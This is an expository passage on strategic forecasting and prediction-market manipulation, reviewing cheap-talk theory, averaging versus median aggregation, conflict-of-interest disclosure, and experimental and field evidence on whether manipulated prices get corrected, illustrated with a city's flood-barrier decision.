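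Even when the method could work, traders may not use it. The 2015 version of the paper finds other equilibria in which the first trader makes the same move regardless of its information, so some information is lost. The paper gives reasons to prefer the equilibria that reveal everything, but it cannot establish which equilibria real traders would reach.

The damage is greater when the second trader doesn't know whether the first has a stake. Suppose the second trader thinks there is a 10% chance of a stake, and that good and bad news are equally likely. A first trader with good news and no stake will move the price to 60% and has no reason to go higher. One with bad news and a stake can copy that move for $40. Chen and colleagues prove that if being believed is worth more than the cost of copying, there is no equilibrium in which the second trader can always tell these two apart. In one equilibrium,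 a first trader with a stake always moves the price to 60%, and the second trader lowers it to 58.2% to allow for the chance that the first had a stake and bad news. The final price is then less than two points too low when the first trader has good news and no stake, but it is 58.2% instead of 40% when the first trader has bad news and a stake.

This is a good argument for making traders disclose their interests, even if nobody intends to compensate them. It rests, however, on the assumptions that the interested trader minds losing money and that somebody trades after him. Huang and Shoham (2014), in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, drop the first assumption. They imagine a market on how often other researchers will cite a paper, in which the paper's author is facing a tenure decision and is willing to lose money to raise the price. Compensation doesn't work on a manipulator who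 is indifferent to money, and his willingness to lose it is no evidence of what he knows. The other trader ignores the manipulator's trade if he knows about him, but if he suspects nothing, the manipulator trades as though he had the best possible news.

Huang and Shoham suggest limiting how far each trade can move the price. Honest traders will usually reach the price they believe in before the manipulator reaches his, so the organiser can stop the market at that point. In their simulations, this often gave a more accurate price when nobody suspected manipulation.

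### Who would pay, and for which stakes?

The sponsor of an ordinary market scoring rule pays no more when extra traders join. Boutilier finds that this saving largely disappears when traders have a stake in the decision. To keep them all participating, the sponsor generally has to add a subsidy that grows in proportion to their number. Five contractors with $1 million each at stake could cost the city $5 million, a quarter of the price of the barrier.

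A company can treat such payments as part of a manager's salary, and its owners benefit from the better decision. A city would have to explain to taxpayers why it had paid a contractor $1 million for a barrier that was never built. It would do better to bar its forecasters from bidding for the work, which removes the contractor's stake without any payment. However, a forecaster who owns a house behind the proposed barrier would still have a stake.

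Compensation also gives people a reason to acquire stakes. Someone who expects the city to consult him could buy land that the barrier would protect, knowing that the city will make up his loss if it doesn't build. Inventing a stake costs even less. If a forecaster with nothing to gain persuades the city that he would make $1 million from the barrier, the city will promise him $1 million if it doesn't build. He then has a reason to understate the risk, because he collects money he isn't owed if the city rejects the barrier.

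The city can't solve this by asking people what their stakes are. Boutilier reports preliminary work with Tuomas Sandholm suggesting that a decision maker who always takes the best action cannot, in general, get honest answers about both the stake and the forecast. The city needs outside evidence of the stake, such as property records or a signed contract. Without that evidence, it may be safer to pay no compensation and treat the forecast as biased advice.

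## What can be learned from biased advisers who are not paid for accuracy?

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and binds nobody. An unpaid forecast is cheap talk when the decision maker is free to ignore it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that cheap talk can be informative even when the adviser has a stake in the decision, provided that the adviser's and the decision maker's goals don't differ too much.

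Suppose a city is choosing the size of a flood barrier, measured as a share of the largest it could build, and the right size is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. An engineer knows the right size but wants the barrier to be 0.05 larger, and the city knows about this bias. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the size built and the size it wants.

The engineer can't credibly state an exact figure. If the city believed him, he would say 0.45 when the right size was 0.40. If the city learned to subtract 0.05, he would say 0.50. He can be believed only if he keeps to a few vague messages, because exaggerating would then lead the city to build a much larger barrier, possibly larger than he wants.

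| Message | Right size | City builds |
|---|---|---|
| "Small" | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "Medium" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| "Large" | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

The city builds the midpoint of whichever range the engineer reports. When the right size is 0.133, he wants 0.183, which is halfway between 0.067 and 0.300, so he is indifferent between saying "small" and "medium". If the right size is any smaller, he prefers "small", and if it is slightly larger, he prefers "medium". The same is true at 0.467 for the next pair of ranges, where he wants 0.517, halfway between 0.300 and 0.733.

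Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT, derives the rule for the cut points. If the bias is b, each one follows from the two before it:

a(n+1) = 2a(n) − a(n−1) + 4b.

Each range is therefore 4b wider than the one below it, or 0.2 wider here. Four ranges would take up at least 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is more than the available length of 1, so at most three messages are possible. In general, N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

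| Bias | Most messages | Cut points | City's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.29 |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the city learns nothing from the adviser and can do no better than build half the barrier every time.

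These figures are the best case for the city. If it ignored the engineer, he would have no reason to say anything meaningful, and the city would be right to keep ignoring him. The model also assumes that he would dislike a barrier that was far too large. A contractor who always wants the biggest barrier would send whichever message led to the biggest one, so his advice on size would be worthless.

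The city could do better by letting the engineer choose the barrier's size, which would then never be more than 0.05 from the right one. Wolitzky gives the best rule for delegating the decision, which here lets the engineer choose any size up to 0.95. But the city would have to promise not to reduce the size he chose, and in the cheap-talk model it can't make such promises. A trigger is such a promise, because a city that commits itself to building whenever its only adviser reports 20% or more lets him decide whether to build.

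### When a second adviser helps

Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, study two advisers who both know the right answer, where the second hears the first's advice before giving his own. If both want a larger barrier than the city does, the city does best to consult only the less biased one, because the other has no reason to expose an exaggeration that also suits him.

Advisers biased in opposite directions are more useful. Consulting both can help even when neither would reveal anything alone, though not when both are extremists. Two opposed advisers still won't reveal everything in a single exchange, but the published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), finds that they may in a longer debate that allows rebuttal.

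Asking the advisers privately and at the same time seems to work better still. If both want a larger barrier, the city can build the smaller of the two sizes they report. Neither gains by exaggerating, because the other's honest report would then decide the size. But Battaglini (1999) shows in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that this fails if either adviser might occasionally be mistaken. If the reports differed, the city couldn't tell which adviser had made a mistake, so it should build something in between, and exaggerating would again help an adviser get a larger barrier. The advisers could also agree beforehand to overstate the size.

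The published paper, Battaglini (2002), is better known for showing that two advisers can reveal everything when the decision has more than one dimension, however large their biases. Suppose the city must choose both the height and the length of the barrier. One adviser wants the barrier to be a metre higher and a metre longer than it should be. The other wants it to be a metre higher but a metre less in length. The city asks the first adviser only for the difference between the right height and the right length, and the second only for their sum.

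If the first adviser overstates the difference, the city makes the barrier higher and reduces its length by the same amount. The height moves closer to what he wants, but the length moves equally far away from what he wants. Because his loss grows with the square of the distance, he loses more on length than he gains on height. For a similar reason, the second adviser has no incentive to lie about the sum. Their answers together give the right height and length. The method works for any two advisers whose biases don't lie along the same line, but the city must know the direction of each bias to choose the questions.

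This result does not help with a single probability, because a single probability has only one dimension. Wolitzky also describes Ambrus and Takahashi's later proof that full revelation can fail when the possible answers have limits, as they would under a fixed budget.

A more serious limitation is that Krishna and Morgan, like Battaglini, assume every adviser knows the right answer. A city with such advisers would have little reason to pool their forecasts. People usually pool forecasts because each forecaster has only some of the evidence. Honest forecasters will then often disagree, so disagreement is no longer a sign of lying. Battaglini accepts that it is more realistic to model advisers who see only samples of the evidence, but finds such models much harder to analyse. Wolitzky expects that in realistic cases several advisers will reveal only part of what they know, and sees little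 research on how much they will reveal.

Even one adviser can be more useful when he knows about two options. In an example from Wolitzky's lecture, a seller has two goods and would be equally happy to sell either to a buyer who will take at most one. The seller can honestly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a developer who wants a grant for either of two projects could rank them honestly. Wolitzky doubts that the seller would stay honest if he slightly preferred to sell one of the goods.

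### The race to exaggerate under averaging

An adviser who knows the city will average his number with others can try to offset theirs. Suppose the right size is 0.5, but Ana wants 0.6 and Ben wants 0.4. If each reports the size they want, the average is 0.5. Ana can raise it to 0.6 by reporting 0.8. Ben can then lower it to 0.4 by reporting 0. Ana responds by reporting 1, which returns the average to 0.5, and neither can report a more extreme number.

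The average is now much less informative than it looks. If Ana always wants 0.1 more than the right size and Ben 0.1 less, they will report 1 and 0 whenever the right size is between 0.4 and 0.6, so the city will see an average of 0.5. If the right size is 0.7, Ben can get the 0.6 he wants by reporting 0.2 while Ana reports 1. A city that knew both biases could work out from the 0.6 average that the right size was 0.7, but if the advisers expected this correction, they would change their reports.

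*Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2003) shows a similar result for larger groups. When everyone votes strategically, averaging leads to a single predictable outcome. Everyone who wants less than that outcome reports the minimum, everyone who wants more reports the maximum, and at most one person reports anything in between.

Organisers often discard the highest and lowest reports to discourage exaggeration, as in figure skating. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) proved in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* that this removes the incentive to exaggerate only if the organiser discards everything except the median. The table applies their results to five advisers who want the pooled forecast to be 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.90.

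| Rule | What they report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average, if nobody exaggerates | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0, 0, 0, 0.75, 1 | 0.35 |
| Average without the highest and lowest | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.33 |
| Median | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.90 | 0.30 |

Under averaging, the adviser who wants 0.35 reports 0.75 to make up for the three zeros. Under the median rule, no adviser can do better than to report the size they want, whatever the others do. But the sizes they want may be wrong, and if most advisers want too large a barrier, the median will be too large as well.

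Francis Galton complained in 1907, in a line that Louis and colleagues quote, that averaging gives "voting power to cranks in proportion to their crankiness". This is especially risky when the average triggers a decision. In the original flood-barrier example, the city builds if five forecasters' mean probability reaches 20%. Without payments for accuracy, any one forecaster who wants the barrier can force the city to build by reporting 100%, because the mean will then be at least 20% even if the other four report zero. If the trigger used the median, it would take three of them.

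Louis and colleagues also tested the three rules in a laboratory with groups of five. People misreported about as much whether or not the rule discarded the highest and lowest reports, and they were more sincere under the median. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, asked groups of five to divide a budget among three projects. Under averaging, people mostly voted for extremes when it was easy to see that this would help them. The other rule, which took the median for each project and scaled the results to fit the budget, left people better off overall, although they often misreported under it too. In two of the four set-ups, one voter could have got exactly what she wanted by misreporting, but nobody worked out how.

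Another possible remedy is to ask advisers to predict what the others will say. Riley (2016), in *Essays in Information Elicitation and Market Design*, imagines three judges who must decide which of two debating teams was better. Each judge has a 40% chance of recognising the first team when it is better and a 90% chance of recognising the second. A majority vote picks the better team 66% of the time. Picking the team with more support than the judges predicted raises this to 75%, if the judges are honest. But a judge who wants his favourite to win can predict that nobody else will support it, which makes its actual support more likely to exceed the prediction. If all three do this, the result is the same as a majority vote. Riley found that a related rule still made 25% to 50% fewer mistakes than majority voting when half of the participants were honest.

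### People tell more truth than the theory predicts

Cai and Wang (2006) tested Crawford and Sobel's model in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*. One person learned which of five possible values was true and sent a message to another, who then chose an action. The messages revealed more, and recipients relied on them more, than in the most informative case the theory allows. Average earnings were still very close to the theory's prediction.

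In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) found similar honesty among Taiwanese participants who played a later five-value version of the game. Behaviour was closer to the theory in a simpler three-value game, so some of the extra honesty may arise because the best lie is hard to work out.

*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* summarises about 25 years of such experiments. As the theory predicts, people convey less information when their interests diverge further. But they show little or no sign of dividing the possible values into ranges. They tend to add something to the true value, so a careful listener can recover much of the truth by subtracting. A city shouldn't count on this lasting, because an adviser who noticed the subtraction could add more. Professional advisers have more time to learn this than people in a laboratory, and usually more at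 stake.

### Disclosing the conflict

In the cheap-talk model, the city knows the engineer's bias exactly, yet his advice can still take only three distinct forms. Disclosing a conflict of interest therefore can't make advice fully informative, even when the listener uses the disclosure perfectly. Yet Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest include disclosure.

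*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports that disclosing a conflict of interest can even make advice worse. In the experiment, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers feel morally free to exaggerate once they have given fair warning, and that they also have a strategic reason to, because they expect listeners to discount what they say.

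In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers report further experiments that support both explanations. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* adds more evidence of harmful effects. Other laboratory studies have had different results, and some suggest that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduce the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that experiments with results favourable to disclosure often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier findings, but the objection is reasonable. A forecaster with a stake in the decision may sincerely believe his exaggerated forecast, and listeners may find it hard to judge how much to discount it.

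When a fixed rule bases the decision on an average of the forecasts, each forecast gets the same weight whether or not the forecaster has declared a conflict of interest. A declaration might therefore encourage him to exaggerate without leading anyone to discount his forecast. To benefit from disclosure, the organisation would have to act on it before pooling the forecasts, for example by leaving out people with large stakes.

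## Why might informed traders correct a manipulated price, and when would they fail?

An organisation that pools unpaid forecasts must work out for itself which ones to discount. In a market, informed traders have a reason to do this, because they can profit by trading against anyone who pushes a price away from its true value. Hanson argues that this can make a market with manipulators more accurate than one without them.

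Hanson's *Rah Price Manipulators* replies to the commentator Matt Yglesias, who feared that coal and oil companies would be willing to lose money in a betting market on climate change if a misleading price helped them defeat clean-energy laws. Hanson argued that such companies would be good for the market because their losses would reward other people for studying the question.

### How a manipulator can pay for accuracy

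*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adapts economist Albert Kyle's standard 1985 model of trading. Some traders pay to learn what a contract is worth. Others, called noise traders, buy or sell for unrelated reasons. A dealer, called the market maker, fills all the orders. He sees only their total and sets the price at his best estimate of the contract's value. Informed traders can profit only because the noise traders' orders hide theirs.

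Hanson and Oprea model a market with a manipulator who wants the price close to a target of his own. Because his orders have nothing to do with the contract's value, they add noise that makes informed trades harder to detect.

Kyle's formulas show the effect in a simple case. Suppose a contract's true value typically differs from its opening price by 20 cents, and a trader can learn the true value for $40. (The typical sizes here are standard deviations.)

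| | No manipulator | Unpredictable manipulator |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size of orders unrelated to value | 1,000 contracts | 3,000 contracts |
| Traders who find it worth paying $40 | 2 | 5 |
| What each expects to earn before that cost | $47 | $45 |
| Typical error in the final price | 11.5 cents | 8.2 cents |

The improvement comes entirely from the three newcomers. If the original two were still the only informed traders, they would place larger orders and earn more, but the price would be no more accurate than before.

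A manipulator's bias doesn't affect the price if traders expect it. If they expect him to buy 2,000 contracts, the market maker allows for that, and the price reacts only to how far his purchases differ from 2,000. Hanson and Oprea find that the manipulator's average target has no effect on prices, while more uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average.

A manipulator can still succeed on a particular day. In the example with five informed traders, buying 3,000 contracts more than expected raises the price by about 7.5 cents. Hanson accepts this but points out that buying 3,000 fewer than expected lowers it by the same amount, and that the typical error across all the possibilities is smaller.

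This result depends on what the other traders know and can afford. Hanson and Oprea assume that these traders have unlimited money, don't mind risk and know how strongly the manipulator wants to influence the price. The traders are unsure only of the manipulator's target, and they know its average and how widely it might vary. Huang and Shoham find it unsurprising that traders who know the average target can cancel it out, and note that the result does not apply to market scoring rules. If traders underestimate how badly an oil company wants a low price, they will mistake some of its selling for trades based on real information.

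How much money informed traders have matters just as much. In the example, their combined orders grow from about 1,400 contracts to 6,700 when the manipulator arrives. If the original two could not afford larger orders and nobody joined them, the typical error would rise to 18.1 cents, almost as large as with no informed traders.

The result is more modest in a related model of *reputation markets*, which assess the quality of content. When users can pay for information, uncertainty about the manipulator's intent does not affect the size of the errors.

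### Selling a sound project into cancellation

In Hanson and Oprea's model, a manipulator can change a contract's price but not its underlying value. A company's share price can affect the company's value, because managers may learn from the price and change their plans. Goldstein and Guembel (2008) show in *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* that a trader with no private information can then profit by selling the shares.

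Suppose a firm is considering a project that is equally likely to add $10 to the value of each share or to subtract $6. On average it adds $2, so the firm will invest unless it hears bad news. A speculator had a 90% chance of learning which kind of project it is, but he learned nothing, and only he knows that.

He can trade one share in each of two rounds. In each round, a noise trader buys a share, sells one or does nothing, with equal probability. The market maker and the firm see only the total of the orders.

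The speculator sells short in both rounds, selling borrowed shares that he must buy back later. If the firm can tell from the orders that he has been selling, it infers that he has either bad news or no news. Bad news is much more likely, and the project would lose $4.55 a share on average, so the firm cancels it. The table counts only the part of the share price that comes from the project.

| What the noise trades hide | Chance | He sells at | The firm | His profit |
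|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sale | 2/3 | $0 and $0 | cancels | $0 |
| Only the first sale | 2/9 | $3.67 and $0 | cancels | $3.67 |
| Both sales | 1/9 | $3.67 and $2 | invests | $1.67 on average |

The speculator makes an average profit of $1.00. He earns about 56 cents of it by selling the first share for more than it is worth. The price of that share can reach $3.67 because the market maker expects the second round to reveal news that would help the firm avoid a bad project, but the speculator knows there is no news to reveal. He earns the other 44 cents because his selling often leads the firm to give up a project worth $2 a share, which lets him buy back his shares for less.

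The manipulation works only if the firm has good reason to learn from the price. In this example, the firm must think that the speculator is informed more than 40% of the time, or it would invest despite his selling. The danger is also greater when the project looks only slightly worthwhile or its value is very uncertain. Still, Goldstein and Guembel find that share prices help the firm on average. If they didn't, managers would ignore them and the manipulation would stop.

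An uninformed speculator can't profit in the same way by buying. Suppose a project would lose money on average, and he buys shares to persuade the firm to go ahead. He pays too much because the price again allows for useful news that isn't coming. If the firm then invests, its mistake lowers the value of his shares. These losses won't deter someone with a stake outside the market, such as a contractor who would earn more from building the project than he lost on the shares.

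Traders who never have any information might not copy the speculator and compete away his profit, because they can't tell when he has good news. If they sold at such a time, they would lose money to him, and Goldstein and Guembel show that such traders may do best not to trade at all. However, their model has only one trader who might be informed, so it doesn't show whether the manipulation would survive competition from a rival who knew that the project was sound.

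They suggest making short selling moderately expensive. In this example, a speculator with bad news expects to earn $2.78 from the same two sales. If nothing else changed, a total charge of $2 would therefore deter the uninformed seller but not the informed one. The firm could also promise to cancel only after very heavy selling, but it would then go ahead with some bad projects.

### Why prices lose information when policy reacts to them

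The same example shows why honest traders may avoid trading on bad news. Suppose a speculator knows that the project will fail and sells a share at $3.67. If the firm goes ahead, the project's contribution falls to −$6 and he gains $9.67. If the firm cancels because of his selling, the contribution is zero and he gains only $3.67. A trader with good news doesn't face this problem, because his buying encourages the firm to make the investment he expects to profit from. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2015) find that informed traders trade less on bad news when decisions respond to prices.

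Boleslavsky, Kelly and Taylor (2017) reach a similar conclusion about governments and managers who watch the market before intervening. The more reliably they fix a problem, the less traders can earn from discovering it. Bond and Goldstein (2015), in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, conclude that a government should sometimes commit to relying less on market prices so that those prices remain informative.

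Even if traders act on everything they know, a price can become ambiguous. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, study company directors and bank supervisors who use share prices to decide when to intervene. Suppose a supervisor's help would raise the value of a bank's shares by $20, but is worth giving only if the shares would otherwise be worth less than $50. If traders expect the supervisor to act correctly, shares in a weak bank worth $45 without help will trade at $65, the same price as shares in a healthy bank worth $65 without help.

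A supervisor who sees only the price can't tell the two banks apart. If he also has an inspection report that values the shares to within $5, he can tell them apart, and the price then gives him the exact value. Bond and colleagues conclude that a decision maker's own information and the market's are complementary. The price may therefore be of little use to someone who hopes it will replace his own investigation.

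Central banks could face an extreme version of this problem. *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (Bernanke and Woodford, 1997) examines the idea that a central bank might adjust its policy until private forecasts of inflation match its target. Suppose the target is 2%, and an oil shock will push inflation to 5% unless the bank raises interest rates. If forecasters trust the bank and predict 2%, it leaves rates unchanged and inflation reaches 5%. If they predict 5%, it raises rates and inflation stays at 2%, so either forecast proves wrong.

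Bernanke and Woodford show that strict targeting of this kind is typically inconsistent with forecasters having correct expectations. Under looser rules based on forecasts, several sets of expectations may each be consistent with the policy they lead to, and nothing determines which will prevail. Bernanke and Woodford conclude that private forecasts may contain useful information, but that a central bank must ultimately rely on its own model of the economy.

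Othman and Sandholm describe a case in which trading stops because any trade would lose money once the decision-maker responded to the price. For example, suppose a contract pays $1 if a bank fails. Its price is 19 cents, prices move in whole cents, and a supervisor will rescue the bank if the price reaches 20. A rescue always works, and all the traders know that the bank will fail without one. Anyone who buys a contract pushes the price to 20 cents, which triggers the rescue and makes the contract worthless. Anyone who sells one leaves the bank to fail and must pay out $1. So nobody trades, the price stays at 19 cents, and the bank fails.

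A large depositor would accept a 19-cent loss to save the bank. But he would buy the contract whether or not the bank needed rescuing, so the supervisor would learn little from the price.

### What to check before relying on informed traders

Suppose the city in the flood-barrier example will build the barrier if the market price reaches 20 cents. The price is now 18 cents, which is also the contract's true value, and a contractor would gain $1 million from the barrier. The city should check four things before relying on other traders to stop him from pushing the price up to 20 cents.

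- How does his gain compare with the depth of the market, meaning the amount he must buy to move the price? To reach 20 cents, he has to buy every contract on offer below that, at an average of about 19 cents. He expects to lose one cent on each, so other traders would have to offer 100 million contracts before his loss matched his gain. Depth can also change quickly. *Price as Focal Point* cites evidence that, as the 2024 US presidential election approached, an order of a given size moved the price on the betting site Polymarket less than a tenth as far as it had early in the market's ten-month life.

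- Do the other traders have enough capital? Someone who sells a contract at 19 cents must set aside another 81 cents in case the surge happens. Selling 100 million would tie up $81 million for an expected profit of $1 million, or about 1.2%. If the contracts took several years to pay out, a savings account would probably earn more, unless the exchange paid interest on deposits. In simulated election betting, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found that a large biased trader could temporarily move the price in proportion to his share of the market's capital. They warn that much of the evidence for accurate markets comes from sites with strict limits, such as PredictIt's $3,500 per trader. In 2024 the exchange Kalshi announced that it could handle single trades of up to $100 million.

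- How much time is left before the decision? In Smart and colleagues' simulation, traders combine their previous estimate with new evidence in each round. If the old estimate has a weight of 30%, the simulation's usual figure, an error of ten percentage points falls below one point after two rounds on average. If its weight is 90%, this takes 22 rounds. Correction takes longer still when traders treat the market price as evidence, because they then absorb some of the manipulator's error. A manipulator who waits until the last minute may face no correction at all.

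- Does anyone get a refund? Hanson and Oprea's argument needs the manipulator's losses to reach the people who bet against him. If he drives down the price of a good option in a decision market and the organisation rejects it, the refunds wipe out both his losses and their profits. Refunds do remove the short seller's profit from a cancelled project, since cancelling the project would also cancel his sales. But they also allow disinterested traders to leave a worse option overpriced, because correcting it fully would void their own trades.

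## What have experiments and betting markets shown about manipulated prices?

Early laboratory experiments supported Hanson's view that other traders will correct a manipulator. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) created an asset that would pay one of three amounts. They told half of the traders one amount it would not pay and told the other half the second amount it would not pay, so the traders together had enough information to identify the payout. Some traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median price. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, report that the other traders knew which way those with the bonus would push the price and allowed for it, so the manipulation had no effect.

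Oprea and colleagues (2007) added observers, who watched the market without trading and earned a fixed sum if they guessed the asset's value correctly. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader received a private signal that was right two times in three. The manipulators shared a target value unrelated to the true one, and their bonus grew with the share of observers who guessed it. They tried to move prices, but the observers guessed as accurately as in markets without manipulators.

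In both experiments, manipulators had to weigh the bonus against their trading losses. They also had a reason to leave the manipulation to others, because if one of them succeeded, all of them earned a bonus. Neither restraint would apply to a single wealthy person who cared only about the decision.

### Manipulators with nothing to lose

Deck and colleagues removed both restraints. Eight traders again received signals that were right two times in three, and one manipulator joined them in 16 of the 20 rounds. The manipulator knew the asset's true value and held a third of the money in the market. He earned nothing from trading, and his pay depended only on how badly the observers did. He received $6.25 for a round if they put half of their money on the wrong value, and $12.50 if they put all of it there. The researchers chose four of the more successful traders from earlier sessions to take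 turns in this role.

The best possible estimate combines all eight signals. If six of them point to 100, for instance, the chance that the asset is worth 100 is 94%. The table shows how closely prices and forecasts correlated with this estimate, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

| | No manipulator | No manipulator, 50% more cash | Manipulator in most rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
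| Forecasts by new observers | 0.45 | 0.64 | −0.37 |
| Forecasts by people who had observed before | | | −0.03 |
| Forecasts by people who had traded before | | | 0.08 |

The session with more cash shows that the manipulator's extra money alone was not enough to spoil the market. When he was trading, new observers did worse than if they had guessed. Their forecasts had a correlation of −0.51 with the asset's true value, so they would have earned more by betting the other way.

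Unfilled bids and offers still contained some information about the asset's value. The manipulators took part in 57% of trades but placed only 22% of the bids and offers, so most of these came from traders with honest signals. On average, offers outnumbered bids by 4.0 when the asset was worthless and by 1.9 when it was worth 100. The observers who earned the most relied on this difference and ignored prices.

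This clue would be hard to use in practice. Offers outnumbered bids whichever value was true, so an observer would need to know the normal balance between them in that market. The comparison also covers only 16 rounds. In addition, a manipulator who knew that observers were watching the bids could place false ones.

Although the manipulators had no reason to seek a trading profit, they made one in almost 70% of the rounds they joined, while the other traders lost 9% on average. This is the reverse of Hanson's argument, in which the manipulator's losses reward the traders who correct the price. But these manipulators had the advantage of knowing the true value, which a contractor or a lobbyist might not know.

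The experiment shows that a manipulator with every advantage can ruin a market, but not how often this would happen, because Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each version. All 30 observers in the manipulated session watched the same eight traders, who may have been unusually bad at pooling what they knew.

### When suspicion is enough

An organisation can also lose the benefit of a sound price by refusing to believe it. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan tested this in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*. In each session, eight traders bought and sold three contracts, only one of which would pay out. Half of the traders could rule out one of the losing contracts, and half could rule out the other. Four managers saw the price of every trade but none of the unfilled bids and offers. After two minutes of trading, they voted for the status quo or for one of three policies, each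 matched to a contract.

Adopting the right policy earned each manager 400 points, worth £4, and adopting either of the two wrong policies cost each manager 400. The status quo paid 100 points, so a manager should have voted for a policy only if she was more than 62.5% sure it was right. Each round had an even chance of including two manipulators among the traders. The manipulators earned 1,000 points if the managers adopted a particular wrong policy and lost 400 if the managers adopted the right one. In seven sessions, everyone learned at the start of each round whether manipulators were present. In the other seven, the managers and the other traders knew only the odds.

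| | None, and everyone knows | None, but people suspect some | Two, and everyone knows | Two, but people only suspect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | 42 | 42 | 56 | 56 |
| Highest price on the right contract | 93% | 95% | 75% | 68% |
| Votes for the right policy | 87.5% | 71.4% | 53.1% | 46.9% |
| Managers adopted the right policy | 92.9% | 76.2% | 58.9% | 42.9% |
| Average value of a manager's vote, if it had decided the outcome | 312 | 237 | 78 | 78 |

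When no manipulators were present, suspicion of manipulation did not make the ranking of the prices less reliable, but votes for the right policy fell by 16 points. Most of the lost votes went to the status quo. With only seven sessions in each group, the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.065), but the rise in votes for the status quo is statistically significant by the usual standard.

Actual manipulators did more damage. The highest-priced policy was still the right one in most markets, but the managers' votes were worth less than the 100 points they could have earned by always choosing the status quo. When managers knew manipulators were present, they cast 30% of their votes for a policy other than the highest-priced one.

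Some caution was reasonable in the sessions where managers knew only the odds. But always following the highest price would have earned them an average of 242 points across all the rounds, compared with about 146 for their actual votes.

A manager might do better by acting only when one price is far ahead. In manipulated markets where the highest price was at least four times the second highest, it was on the right contract in 25 of 28 cases. But only a quarter of the manipulated markets had such a clear leader. Manipulators could also exploit this rule just by making the prices unclear, because they earned 100 points from the status quo and lost 400 if the managers adopted the right policy.

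### Bets that wore off

Outside the laboratory, Camerer (1998) bet on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled the bets about 12 minutes later. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports that the effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes. Racetrack odds depend on each horse's share of the money bet, so cancelling a bet removes its direct effect. The experiment was therefore more a test of whether other bettors would follow a false signal than of whether they would spend money to correct one.

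Rhode and Strumpf placed 15 bets in two linked markets on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, during the 2000 US presidential election. They also studied about a century of attempts to manipulate political betting. In a passage that Deck and colleagues quote, they conclude that almost every attack moved prices at first, but "prices returned close to their previous levels". Hansen and colleagues (2004) likewise found only a short-lived effect when a political party urged its supporters to push up prices before the 1999 Berlin state election.

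We can learn little from this evidence about small, lasting effects. Rasooly and Rozzi point out that nobody knows how a historical price would have moved without the manipulator. Fifteen bets in two linked markets are also too few to distinguish a lasting shift of a few points from ordinary price movements.

### Pushing 817 prices at random

Rasooly and Rozzi therefore ran a much larger experiment on Manifold. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they chose 817 markets on subjects such as artificial intelligence, US politics and the war in Ukraine. In each one they chose at random whether to bet enough to raise the price by five percentage points, bet enough to lower it by five, or do nothing. Manifold's users traded in a currency they could turn into donations to charity, and no bet cost more than the equivalent of $2.

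The raised and lowered markets started ten points apart. The gap shrank to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Other traders therefore reversed a quarter of the push in the first week, but less than half of it within 60 days. The 60-day gap is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

A push of this size would have been enough to trigger construction of the flood barrier. If someone raised the price from 18% to 23%, the average rate of reversal would leave it at almost 22% after a week and just under 21% after 60 days, still above the 20% trigger.

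Correcting these prices paid little, which may be one reason so few people did it. In a market priced near 50%, someone who undid a $2 push could expect to earn about ten cents, and might have to wait months for it. A price that triggered a public project would probably attract more attention.

Some markets recovered faster than others. The table shows how much of the push had disappeared after a week.

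| Feature of the market | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the 24 hours before the bet | 51% | 19% |
| The same question on Metaculus, a rival forecasting site | 47% | 23% |
| A large number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| A large number of comments | 31% | 16% |
| A large total volume of trade | 31% | 19% |

"Large" here means at or above the middle of the sample. Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant by the usual standard, although those for Metaculus, traders and comments come close. The researchers didn't assign these features at random, so the features may not have caused the faster recovery. Even among the quarter of markets with the most traders, about 63% of the push remained after a week.

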